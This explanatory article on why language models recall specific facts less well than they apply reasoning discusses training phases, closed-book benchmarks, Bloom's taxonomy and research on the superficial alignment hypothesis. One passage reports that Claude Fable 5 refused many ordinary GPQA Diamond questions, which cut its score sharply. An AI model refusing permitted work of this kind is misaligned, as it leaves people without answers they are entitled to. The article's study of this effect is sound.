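# Why language models recall specific facts less reliably than they apply reasoning

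## Recall questions, application questions and how a model is trained

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next. This lets it answer questions, write code and work through mathematics. Language models often solve problems that defeat most people and then get a date, a name or a dose wrong. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 96% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 31% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. This comparison is weak evidence on its own because the two tests differ in difficulty, and professional exams often show the opposite pattern. *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier oncology studies in which GPT-4, an older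 model, did better on factual recall than on complex cases.

A common explanation of this unevenness starts from training, which runs in phases that use different data and reward different things.

### Parameters and pretraining

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between the units of a neural network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that changes these strengths when the model makes mistakes. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and no separate table of facts, so anything it can state about iodine or the French Revolution without outside help must come from those parameters. Researchers call this its parametric knowledge.

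Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then raises the probability of the token that did follow. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as

J(θ) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and xₜ for the token at position t. Take the sentence "The half-life of iodine-131 is 8 days". If the model gives "8" a probability of one half, that token adds −0.69 to the sum. At one in a hundred it adds −4.6, so there is more to gain by correcting it. Every token has the same weight in this sum. The "8" counts for as much as the "is" before it, and a fact that appears in a single document gets very few chances to count at all.

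Pretraining, the first and largest phase, trains the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Few developers disclose what text they use, but Ettinger and colleagues published theirs. It contains 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code. Most of the rest was mathematical text. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%. Pretraining and two short follow-on stages took about 47 of the 56 days the team spent training the 32-billion-parameter model.

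Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on the same base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models could recall the fact, but they responded to the prompt differently.

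### Post-training

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and it usually begins with instruction tuning. The model trains on example requests paired with good responses, still by next-token prediction, now applied to the response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose approach later ones followed. Hired contractors wrote the responses to about 13,000 prompts. Olmo 3 Think used about 2.3 million examples, with responses from other language models, and roughly seven in ten were mathematics, science or code. Lambert describes instruction tuning as mainly teaching format and the basis of instruction-following.

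Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grades whole answers, whereas instruction tuning trains a model to produce one given answer token by token. Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm adjusted its parameters towards answers that the reward model scored highly, so the training rewarded answers that people like. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so their preferences evidently depended on much besides the amount a model had stored.

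Developers have since found cheaper ways to get the same kind of signal. Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs of answers, each with a better answer from a strong model and a worse one from a much weaker model, and trained Olmo 3 Think directly on the contrast between the two.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces preference judgments with a check against known answers. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* gives the objective as the expected value of r(o, a), where o is a response sampled from the model, a is the correct answer, and r is the reward a program assigns by comparing them, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The Olmo team trained Olmo 3 Think this way on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat, using a language model as judge where no program could check the answer. For each question, the algorithm samples a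 group of answers and makes the above-average ones more likely. If all the answers in a group fail or all succeed, there is no contrast to learn from, so the Olmo team discards the group.

This method could also be used for factual questions, since a program can check "8 days" as easily as a sum. But *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes its use as largely confined to formal settings.

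The phases also overlap more than their names suggest. After the main pretraining run, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens in a stage they call midtraining, which counts as part of building the base model. About 19% of that text was synthetic mathematics, 8% was written-out reasoning and 6% was instruction data. During this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8, before post-training had begun. A skill seen in the finished model may therefore come from an earlier stage.

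### Closed-book tests, thinking and repeated samples

To measure parametric knowledge, testers ask closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents, search or other tools. Zhou and colleagues did this with 562 practice questions for a Chinese radiation oncology exam. They switched off web browsing, memory, plug-ins, code execution and document retrieval, and opened a new session for each question so that nothing carried over.

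A closed-book test can still allow thinking, which is text that a model generates before its final answer, either because the prompt asks for it or because training has made it routine. The Olmo team let models write up to 32,768 tokens per question and removed the thinking before scoring. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain why thinking helps with long problems. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which is too little for a problem with many dependent steps, but it can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. It is less clear how this would help with a question that asks for a bare fact, since there may be no intermediate results to work out.

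Testers also have to decide how to draw an answer from the model's probabilities. They can take the likeliest token at every step, which in principle gives the same answer each time. Or they can sample, so that less likely tokens sometimes appear and the answer varies between runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

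pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model answers the iodine question with "8 days" 10% of the time and "6 days" 60% of the time, a tester who takes only the most likely answer will mark it wrong on every run. When answers are sampled instead, pass@1 is 10%, pass@10 is 65% and pass@50 is above 99%, so whether the model appears to know the fact depends on the measure.

Guessing also raises scores when k is high. On a question with five options, random picks reach a pass@10 of 89%, so the measure reflects knowledge only where a blind guess rarely succeeds. Nwadike and colleagues observe that most published scores are pass@1 or simple accuracy, but even these can vary between runs. The Olmo team averaged 32 runs per question on AIME, a short mathematics contest, while Zhou and colleagues asked each exam question once and list that among their study's limitations.

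### Two kinds of question

A model answers a recall question by producing one stored fact, such as a date, a name or a dose. An application question requires applying facts or rules to a case, and the facts may come with the question or be left for the model to recall. Zhou and colleagues made nearly the same distinction, counting an item as recall if it called for a specific clinical fact, dose or guideline clause, and as reasoning if the candidate had to combine a patient's details into a diagnosis or treatment plan. Two senior oncologists sorted the items independently, arriving at 346 recall and 216 reasoning questions. Their agreement was high, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

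Most exam studies take their labels from Bloom's taxonomy or a simplified version of it. Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, published the taxonomy with colleagues in 1956 so that universities could exchange test items that measured the same objective. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) sets out the six categories of the revised version, shown here with an example of each.

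| Category | Mental operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieve something from long-term memory | State the half-life of iodine-131 |
| Understand | Work out what a message means | Explain what a half-life of 8 days means |
| Apply | Carry out a procedure in a given situation | Calculate how much is left after 24 days |
| Analyse | Break material into parts and relate them | Separate decay from excretion in a patient's falling readings |
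| Evaluate | Judge against criteria | Decide whether a hospital stores its iodine waste for long enough |
| Create | Put elements together into something new | Draw up a storage plan for the waste |

The revised taxonomy lists the kinds of knowledge separately: factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive (knowledge about thinking itself). A student can remember a procedure or a date, for example. The recall questions discussed here fall under both "remember" and "factual".

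These categories describe kinds of mental operation, not how difficult questions are. Krathwohl orders them roughly from simple to complex, but explaining something ("understand") can be more complex than executing a routine procedure ("apply"). A question that requires only a simple operation can also be hard. For example, few people can state the half-life of iodine-131 from memory, though many can halve a number three times.

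AI researchers sometimes confuse Bloom's levels with difficulty. *RouterArena* (2025), a benchmark for software that directs each question to a suitable model, uses a prompt that equates the levels with "cognitive difficulty" and calls for the highest level that might apply. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between Bloom categories (p = 0.065). This is some evidence against equating the two, although the study compared so few systems that it could easily have missed a real difference.

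Sorting the questions takes judgement. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) calls the labels subjective and dependent on context, since one class of students may have memorised the answer to a problem that another has to work out. Some researchers use coarser labels. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), for instance, labels questions as recall, conceptual or applied.

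The iodine example makes the division between recall and application concrete, because one small change of wording moves the question across it.

The question "What is the half-life of iodine-131?" tests recall. Someone who has never seen the answer, 8 days, can't work it out from the wording and can only guess.

The question "The half-life is 8 days; what share remains after 24 days?" supplies the fact and tests its application. Twenty-four days is three half-lives, so ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth, remains. The solver still needs stored knowledge of what a half-life is, but this general rule applies to every radioactive substance.

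"What share of iodine-131 remains after 24 days?" requires a model to recall the half-life and do the arithmetic. The answer is one eighth, but if a model gets it wrong, we can't tell which step failed. A model that replies "one sixteenth" may have done the arithmetic correctly but used a half-life of 6 days instead of 8. Scores on such questions also tend to be lower than scores on either part alone. If a model recalls the half-life 80% of the time and does the arithmetic correctly 90% of the time, and the two are independent, it will get both right only 72% of the time.

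Most questions that benchmarks call "reasoning" are built like this last one. A clinical case gives the patient's age, symptoms and scan results, and the candidate has to supply the staging rules and the dose. The 1956 taxonomy already treated knowledge as the precondition for all the skills listed after it, as Armstrong explains in *Bloom's Taxonomy*. Some "reasoning" items require only recall. Nwadike and colleagues point to a question in MMLU, a widely used suite of multiple-choice tests, that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A memorised definition is enough to get the answer, "appeal to ignorance".

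A model may do better on an exam's application questions than on its recall questions because the two sets require different facts, or because the cases in the application questions contain clues that the recall questions lack. The higher score does not come from applying facts that the model cannot recall.

According to the common explanation, a model draws on what it stored during pretraining to answer recall questions, and on what it learned in post-training to answer application questions.

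## What the test scores show

The common explanation depends on models recalling facts less well than they apply them. General benchmarks mostly show this pattern, but most studies of professional exams find the reverse. Any account of the gap has to fit both sets of results.

### Tests built from obscure facts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a closed-book test called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and each has one short, exact answer. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as only partly correct. The agent rewrote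 questions that didn't make sense without their source text and dropped others, including one about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed. It also tried the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set hard.

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. Nobody is an expert in all 42 topics, so any one person would probably do very badly.

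The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A correct answer earns a point, an incorrect one loses a point, and a partly correct or declined answer earns nothing:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A model that answers every question and gets half right scores 0, and so does a model that declines every question. When the test launched in late 2025, declining everything would have earned fourth place among 36 models. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But when GPT-5 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time, or on about 49% of all questions, so its net score was around −10. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 despite a lower accuracy of 36%, because it declined to answer more often. Fewer than 2% of the questions needed information first published in 2025, so outdated training data alone doesn't explain the low scores.

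Artificial Analysis replaced this version in October 2026 with one of 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that models now answer too reliably to distinguish one model from another, removed the 600 questions it had already published, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, but *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists an accuracy of 68% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but because the new one is harder, the rise from 39% to 68% in about a year probably understates the improvement.

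Accuracy and net score still rank the models differently. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and answered wrongly on only 11% of the questions it didn't get right. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore gave fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but was much better at declining when it would have been wrong. Accuracy is the better measure of how much a model can recall, though a cautious model may withhold some answers that it would have got right.

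Caution distorted another well-known test much more. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, science, art and sport, and the answers are mostly dates, people, numbers and places. *SimpleQA Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that when models were given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore could not have scored above 36%, however much it knew. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The models it retested then declined under 1% of the questions on average, down from 15%, and Epoch AI retired the earlier scores.

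Older SimpleQA Verified figures need care for the same reason. Haas, Yona and colleagues, who built the test at Google, reported a best score of 55.6, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers. A model that attempted 36% of the questions and got every one right would have an F1 score of 53, about the same as a model that attempted every question and got 53% right.

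### The same models on reasoning tests

Scores on reasoning tests are now much higher. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the Artificial Analysis ranking with 96.3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

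On AA-Omniscience, which tests recall, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44, calculated as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its accuracy is therefore between 44%, if it gave no wrong answers, and 72%, if it answered every question. Even 72% is 24 points below its GPQA score. Anthropic's models show a similar difference. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the benchmark's hardest tier. Its successor's accuracy on AA-Omniscience is 68%.

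The scores suggest that Claude models' performance on hard mathematics has risen much faster than their recall of obscure facts. In early 2026, as The Decoder notes, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. An older Claude model had already reached 36% on AA-Omniscience, so comparing the two tests then would have favored recall over reasoning, the opposite of the current result. The two percentages are not on a common scale, however.

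Like most tests labelled as reasoning tests, GPQA also requires recall. Models that score 96% therefore recall many specialised facts, at least in the sciences the test covers.

Refusals affect reasoning scores too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI ran GPQA Diamond with an older Claude model answering any question that Claude Fable 5 refused. The score was 93.18%. With refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, which would have put Claude Fable 5 behind many weaker models and well below its successor's score for recall.

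A fairer comparison would use one exam, one format and one grader. HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of a very hard academic test called Humanity's Last Exam, comes closer to this. It has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and Artificial Analysis grades both halves the same way. The halves contain different questions, though, so a gap between their scores could just mean that one half is harder.

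### How thinking and the choice of test change the gap

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports the same models' scores with and without thinking on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and on one set of math problems, MATH.

| Model | Thinking | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Off | 45.2% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
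| GPT-OSS-20B | On | 60.1% | 30.7% | 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Off | 41.4% | 23.1% | 71.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | On | 55.1% | 28.0% | 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Off | 11.8% | 6.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | On | 12.7% | 7.4% | 64.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B scores 19 points higher on TriviaQA than on MATH with thinking off, but 21 points lower with thinking on. The parameters and questions are the same, so the direction of the gap depends on whether the model can write out its working. Olmo-3-7B-Think gains about 14 points on both tests with thinking on, so its gap stays at about 30 points.

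The choice of recall test matters about as much. TriviaQA and Natural Questions are both closed-book tests of facts, but with thinking on, GPT-OSS-20B's MATH score is 21 points above its TriviaQA score and 50 points above its Natural Questions score. A single figure for the recall gap would therefore mean very little here.

With thinking off, the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters), has the most lopsided results. It answers about one in eight TriviaQA questions correctly but solves nearly two thirds of the MATH problems. GPT-OSS-20B, which has many more parameters, does much better on facts and much worse on mathematics with thinking off. Recall and mathematical skill evidently vary separately across models.

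Jackson and colleagues found something similar when they compared AA-Omniscience with an index of general ability. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had a better net score than some newer models that beat it on most other tests. Part of that difference may come from caution, since the net score rewards declining to answer.

### The same questions with and without the facts

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, ask a model the same questions twice, first closed-book and then with the relevant Wikipedia page supplied. Because the questions are the same, a difference in scores can't come from one set being harder, as it could when comparing a history quiz with a mathematics paper.

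The benchmark has 9,045 questions, which 44 annotators wrote from Wikipedia tables. Every answer is a list of three to ten items. For example, the answer to one question is the three Bruno Mars songs that he both performed and choreographed and that received MTV nominations for best choreography between 2010 and 2024. Harder questions also require details of each item, such as who received an award nomination and whether it won.

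A program pairs each item in the model's list with the closest item in the reference list, and a language model judges whether each pair matches. Suppose the reference has four items and the model lists five, of which three are right. The model's list then covers 75% of the reference list, and 60% of its items are correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, about 67. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared the automatic scores with human grading of 3,313 items and found a correlation of 0.965.

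Without thinking or documents, the best of the models was GPT-5.4, with 36.5. Claude Opus 4.7 had 35.0, and most of the others scored below 20. Thinking raised every model's score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with thinking was the only one to pass 50 on the questions that ask for details. The Wikipedia page helped far more than thinking did. It added between 34 and 65 points for the nine models that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested with it. Four of them show the range:

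| Model | Plain lists, closed-book | Lists with details, closed-book | Plain lists, page supplied | Lists with details, page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.0 | 22.4 | 86.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.2 | 15.1 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.0 | 7.3 | 83.2 | 76.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 5.1 | 0.5 | 43.7 | 28.7 |

Over all the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6 closed-book and 84.7 with the page. It gained about 50 of the 65 points it had been missing, so most of its failures came from missing facts. It could already filter the facts and arrange them in a list. Ministral 3 3B, a much smaller model, gained only about a third of its missing points, so it often failed even when it had the facts.

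The ranking of the models changed as well. Gemma 4 31B was well behind GPT-5.4 mini closed-book, but ahead of it when the page was supplied. If the closed-book scores had mainly measured how well models read instructions and build lists, the ranking should have stayed much the same.

Closed-book, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21 points lower on list questions that asked for details than on those that didn't. With the page supplied, the gap was only 3 points, which suggests that the complex questions were harder mostly because they required more facts. A tester who saw only the closed-book scores might have blamed complexity instead. For Ministral 3 3B, supplying the page widened the gap from 5 points to 15, so some of its trouble with complex questions does come from their complexity.

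The rise probably exaggerates how much models fail to recall. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked each reference list for completeness against a single Wikipedia table. A model answering from memory will lose points for a correct item missing from that table, while the same model with the page in view can follow the table. For example, one question asks about stunt awards for the film *John Wick: Chapter 4* and who received them. For three of the four awards, the reference answer lists the film as the recipient, so a model that named the stunt coordinators from memory could lose points for a sensible answer. This effect might account for a few points of the rise, but probably not 50.

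Supplying the page also means that the model no longer has to recall the facts and may be able to copy several rows from the table almost unchanged. ListQA therefore shows that models can use these facts when they have them, but it tests only fairly simple uses of them. It does not show how well the same models would handle a difficult problem based on the same facts.

### Professional exams

Most exam studies that sort questions by cognitive level find that models do better on recall. Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani (2023) gave GPT-4 1,956 questions in the style of the American neurology board exam. It scored 88.5% on lower-order questions, which mainly require remembering and basic understanding, and 82.0% on higher-order questions, which require applying or analysing information. With that many questions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the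 direction of the difference matters more here than its size.

Residency exams gave a smaller difference in the same direction for GPT-4o, a later model, and a pharmacy exam gave a larger one.

| Exam | Lower cognitive level | Higher cognitive level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology boards (GPT-4, 2023) | 88.5% | 82.0% | 6.5 points |
| Residency exams (GPT-4o) | 87.2% | 84.7% | 2.5 points |
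| Pharmacy ("remember" against "analyse") | 86.7% | 65.6% | 21.1 points |

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs Meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, sorted widely used benchmarks by the level of Bloom's taxonomy they test and found that models generally did better at the lower levels. Their survey compares different benchmarks, so it has the same weakness as comparing AA-Omniscience with FrontierMath. The exam studies are stronger evidence because the questions in each come from one subject and usually share a format.

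But the exam studies don't isolate reasoning either, since most higher-order questions also depend on recall. ListQA suggests that recall has a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower on complex questions, but most of that gap disappeared when it was given the facts. Missing facts could also explain some of the 21-point drop in pharmacy. A tester could check by supplying the relevant drug facts with each "analyse" question and measuring how much the score rose.

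### Rare facts, textbook facts and thinking

Recall may be less reliable than reasoning for rare facts but more reliable for textbook material, which would reconcile the two sets of results. A neurology board exam tests facts that every neurologist has to learn and that textbooks, lecture notes and revision guides repeat, while AA-Omniscience includes questions on facts like the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

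ListQA offers some support for this within a single test. Every model did better on questions about timeless facts than on questions tied to particular years. Scores were highest for questions about South and North America and lowest for those about Africa and Asia. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran attribute both patterns to how often training text repeats the facts. That is plausible, but these comparisons don't measure how often each fact appears in the text. Questions about particular years may also be harder to work through.

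ListQA also illustrates that a fact can be rare even when its subject is famous. The annotators chose popular people and topics, and the models still did badly. Many pages mention Bruno Mars, but few mention which of his songs was nominated for choreography he created himself.

The question format probably contributes too. Board exams are multiple-choice, and AA-Omniscience requires the model to produce the answer itself. A model that can't produce 24.8 unaided may still pick it out of five options. Multiple choice also helps with application questions, but it may help more with recall questions, which have no other steps to get wrong. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA also use questions chosen because models found them hard, which lowers recall scores for reasons unrelated to how common the facts are.

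Rarity alone does not fit the scores on every exam. In the radiation oncology study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 71% on recall and 81% on reasoning, although the questions came from exam preparation material. Many of the recall questions asked for exact doses or guideline clauses, which may be rarer in training text than the contents of a neurology textbook. Rarity could then explain the gap, but only if we decide which exam questions count as textbook material after seeing the scores.

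Differences between generations of models may explain it better. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered without the trained thinking that newer models use, while GPT-5 can think at length. Switching thinking on took GPT-OSS-20B from scoring 19 points higher on TriviaQA than on MATH to scoring 21 points higher on MATH. The older exam results could therefore reflect models that were weak at working through cases, and some of those gaps might shrink or reverse if current models answered the same questions.

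These two accounts are compatible. How common a fact is mainly affects the recall score, while room to think often raises the application score more than the recall score. Because the two scores can change separately, either can be higher. The gap should be widest when a model that can think at length is tested on obscure facts and self-contained problems, which is roughly the comparison between AA-Omniscience and FrontierMath.

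## The view that facts come from pretraining and the skill of using them from post-training

Recall and the skill of applying facts can improve separately, so they may come from different phases of training. According to *Gradual Learning* (2024), a widely held view is that models acquire knowledge mainly in pretraining, while later training mostly teaches them to extract and apply it. There is good evidence that most facts come from pretraining, but the view explains recall less well, since recall seems to need some training of its own.

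### The argument for the view

A fact missing from the pretraining text is unlikely to appear in post-training, which uses much less text. Even if each of Olmo 3's instruction-tuning examples had been 10,000 tokens long, together they would have contained only 0.4% as much text as its main pretraining run. Most of the examples were also technical, and technical examples rarely mention facts such as a pop singer's choreography awards.

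Post-training examples are also much more alike in form than in the facts they contain. If 10,000 examples each answer a different factual question, all of them train the model to give an answer and stop, but each fact gets only one example. Practice at working through problems step by step can also help with new problems, whereas learning the half-life of iodine-131 doesn't help with the half-life of caesium-137.

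Reinforcement learning is even less able to add facts, because it works by making some of the model's own answers more likely. It can't reward "8 days" until the model produces it. If the model gives that answer once in a million samples and the algorithm draws eight samples per question, there will almost never be a correct answer to reinforce. A model can build up a method of proof by succeeding on easier problems first, but the half-life question has no easier version to learn from.

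If this view is right, post-training should raise application scores much more than recall scores. The exam results loosely fit that prediction, since GPT-4 did better on recall and the later GPT-5 did better on reasoning. But the two models took different exams, so the evidence is weak.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the evidence for this view comes from work on a related idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people.

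To test it, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters, training it further on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens) without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%.

So 1,000 examples can produce an assistant that people like. But a crowd worker may well prefer a clear, well-organised answer even if it contains a wrong date, so these ratings are weak evidence of how well the model recalls facts.

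Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base version the same text so far and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat version had produced. The base version ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The larger differences were mostly over words like "However", "Thank" and "Remember". In one answer, the key word was "Chihuahua", which the base version also ranked first.

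Lin and colleagues then tried to make a base model act as an assistant without changing its parameters. Their prompt, called URIAL, consists of general instructions and as few as three example answers in a helpful style. On their own tests, base models with this prompt matched or beat the post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

In the token comparison, the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written. After "Thank you for asking! The", the base model may state the right fact, but it might never have written that opening itself. The comparison therefore suggests that the base model has the fact and can produce it after a suitable opening, but it is weaker evidence that the base model could answer the question unaided. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects more broadly that these studies show how far light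 methods can go but don't measure how much of ordinary post-training is superficial.

The hypothesis also differs from the common explanation in attributing both knowledge and capabilities to pretraining. The common explanation attributes the skill of applying facts to post-training, so evidence for the full hypothesis is evidence against that claim.

Later work has mostly challenged the claim about capabilities. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy scored 14.7% on GSM8K, a test of such problems, and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time, which suggests that preference can be a very poor guide to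 correctness.

Raghavendra and colleagues also found that about 100 examples removed most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar division in a 1-billion-parameter model, where a little fine-tuning taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

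Both results fit the common explanation better than the original hypothesis. Another test by Raghavendra and colleagues does too. It used 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. One question asks for the father of the singer who had Spotify's biggest hit of 2023. To answer it, the model needs a new fact (the singer is Miley Cyrus) and then an older one (her father is Billy Ray Cyrus). The test compared a base model with a copy fine-tuned on other two-step questions.

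| Model | Before learning the events | After fine-tuning on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned on two-step questions | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that post-training helps a model absorb new facts as well as use them. The table supports the claim about using facts better. Fine-tuning on the events added 25 points for the base model and 28 for the model that had practiced two-step questions. Putting the event in the prompt added 22 points for the base model and 44 for the other. The practice doubled the gain from having the new fact in the prompt but made little difference to the gain from training on it.

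Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that critics and supporters were partly talking past each other, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They suggest measuring how much information a model needs to be given before it does a task well:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses the parameters θ and scores at least δ on task T

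The program has to contain any prompt, training examples or extra parameters that it uses. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs, whose lengths give an upper limit on it. Base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program that short can't contain much arithmetic or many facts, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its parameters.

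The best score obtained from Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K was 1.1% with random parameters and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching a base model's best performance often took programs of megabytes, and in one case about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte hardly helped. Pretraining thus made good performance possible, and post-training reduced the program length needed to reach it. The post-training data included GSM8K's practice problems, which probably accounts for part of the effect. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about recall.

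### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base version of GPT-4 with the version after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from exams designed for people. The base version averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

This result supports only the part of the common explanation about facts, though people sometimes cite it in support of the whole. OpenAI's exams ranged from art history to the LSAT, a law school admission test that depends heavily on reasoning. If RLHF had taught GPT-4 to apply the facts it had stored, its average score should have gone up. In this comparison, both the facts and the skill of using them seem to have come from pretraining.

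The test conditions helped the base version, because the prompts included worked examples with explanations and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. The prompts thus provided the format that post-training would otherwise have to teach. RLHF also rewards answers that people prefer, so a flat exam average is weak evidence about later training that rewards correct solutions.

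RLHF did raise GPT-4's score a lot on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, but it also made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

If models get most of their facts from pretraining, they might be slow to learn new ones afterwards. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on a base version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

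The researchers first tested which facts the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions, each time recording its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions. For another 24%, the most likely answer was right every time. For the rest, the correct answer appeared only sometimes.

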